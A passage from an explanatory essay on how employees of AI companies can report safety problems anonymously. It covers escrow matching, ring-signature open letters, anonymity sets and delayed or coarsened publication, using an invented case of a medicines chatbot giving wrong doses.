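The comparison is a little unfair to escrow, because people should be more willing to use it than to report alone. But they would have to be much more willing for escrow to work as often. If each of the five witnesses has a 5% chance of reporting alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one does. For escrow to have the same chance of producing a match, each witness would need about an 18% chance of using it. With only two witnesses, each would need a 31% chance.

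Escrow was designed to catch repeat offenders, who may have dozens of victims. Many important events at AI companies happen once, and only a few people see them. If only one engineer opened a log before someone deleted it, no other report will ever match hers. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 others to join her, but a safety team may have fewer than 50 members.

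The witnesses' decisions may not be independent either. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of a match would be 20% instead of 26%. Two people who file may also describe the problem differently. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" and "fraud" as example tags. One witness to the manager's message could reasonably choose the first and another the second, and an automatic system that requires identical tags would keep both reports sealed. Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, has told TIME about a plan to use secure language models for the matching, which might solve this.

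Waiting is also dangerous when the product is already in use, because the chatbot could give many more wrong doses before a second employee came forward. The first employee could set a date after which her report goes to a lawyer even without a match. For an urgent fault, Psst's option of immediate advice is better.

Escrow suits open letters better, because many people can sign the same one. *Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* describes a tool that keeps signatories anonymous until enough people, at least eight, have signed, then reveals them all at once. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter anonymously might have preferred this tool if they could have found four more signatories.

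### How a few details identify an author

Even a perfect proof of employment can't protect an employee from what she writes. The people who could have written a report are its *anonymity set*. If she proves only that she has an email address at a company with 2,000 staff, the set has 2,000 members. Each detail in her report makes it smaller, as in this invented example:

| What the report reveals | People who could have written it |
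|---|---|
| The author works at the company | 2,000 |
| She works on the medicines chatbot | 60 |
| She could open the internal test log | 12 |
| She saw the manager's message | 5 |

Details can identify a reporter even if none of them is secret. A fact that applies to half the staff, such as working in a particular office, halves the number of people the reporter could be. Eleven such facts, if unrelated to each other, are enough to single out one person among 2,000, because halving 2,000 eleven times leaves about one.

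The reporting tool can also narrow the set of possible reporters. If only three employees had ever registered with an escrow, the company would have three suspects before reading the report. Arun and colleagues therefore suggest that people register when they join a company, before they have anything to report. The organisations running the escrow would also file dummy reports at random times, so that an observer couldn't connect a new deposit with a recent event.

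### Vaguer reports and later publication

A recipient can enlarge the anonymity set by publishing less. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports replace free text with categories broad enough for each to contain a reasonable number of reports. A rare combination of categories can still identify an incident. If a form has four questions with five possible answers each, there are 625 combinations, and most of the first 100 reports could easily have a combination that no other report shares. With two questions, there are 25 combinations, and 100 reports would average four per combination.

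But the chatbot's developer wouldn't know from "health" and "wrong number" to look for weights typed in pounds, and someone doing triage couldn't distinguish a doubled dose from a wrong opening time for a pharmacy. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the amount of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, someone trying to reproduce the fault, or a court. The developer could then get the exact wording that triggers the error while the public database shows only the category.

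Publishing only totals is not completely safe either, because people can exploit the rules for releasing them. Suppose a database shows a category once it contains five reports. A company that suspects one of its employees has filed a report could submit four false ones in the same category. If the category appears, the company knows that at least one other report exists. Limiting each person to one account would make this harder.

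Delaying publication helps protect a reporter's identity if more people learn the facts in the meantime. If an internal review shows the manager's message to 40 people within a month of the launch, a report published then could have come from any of 40 people instead of five. But if the chatbot gives three wrong doses a day, keeping the report from the developer for that month would allow about 90 more wrong doses. It is better to send the developer the technical details at once and delay only the publication.

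The employee could also report the dosing error separately, from home, as an ordinary customer. She can include every detail needed to reproduce it, and as long as she leaves out anything only staff would know, the report could have come from anyone who uses the chatbot. She can give the manager's message to a lawyer, who has time to work out how to use it without pointing to one of five people.
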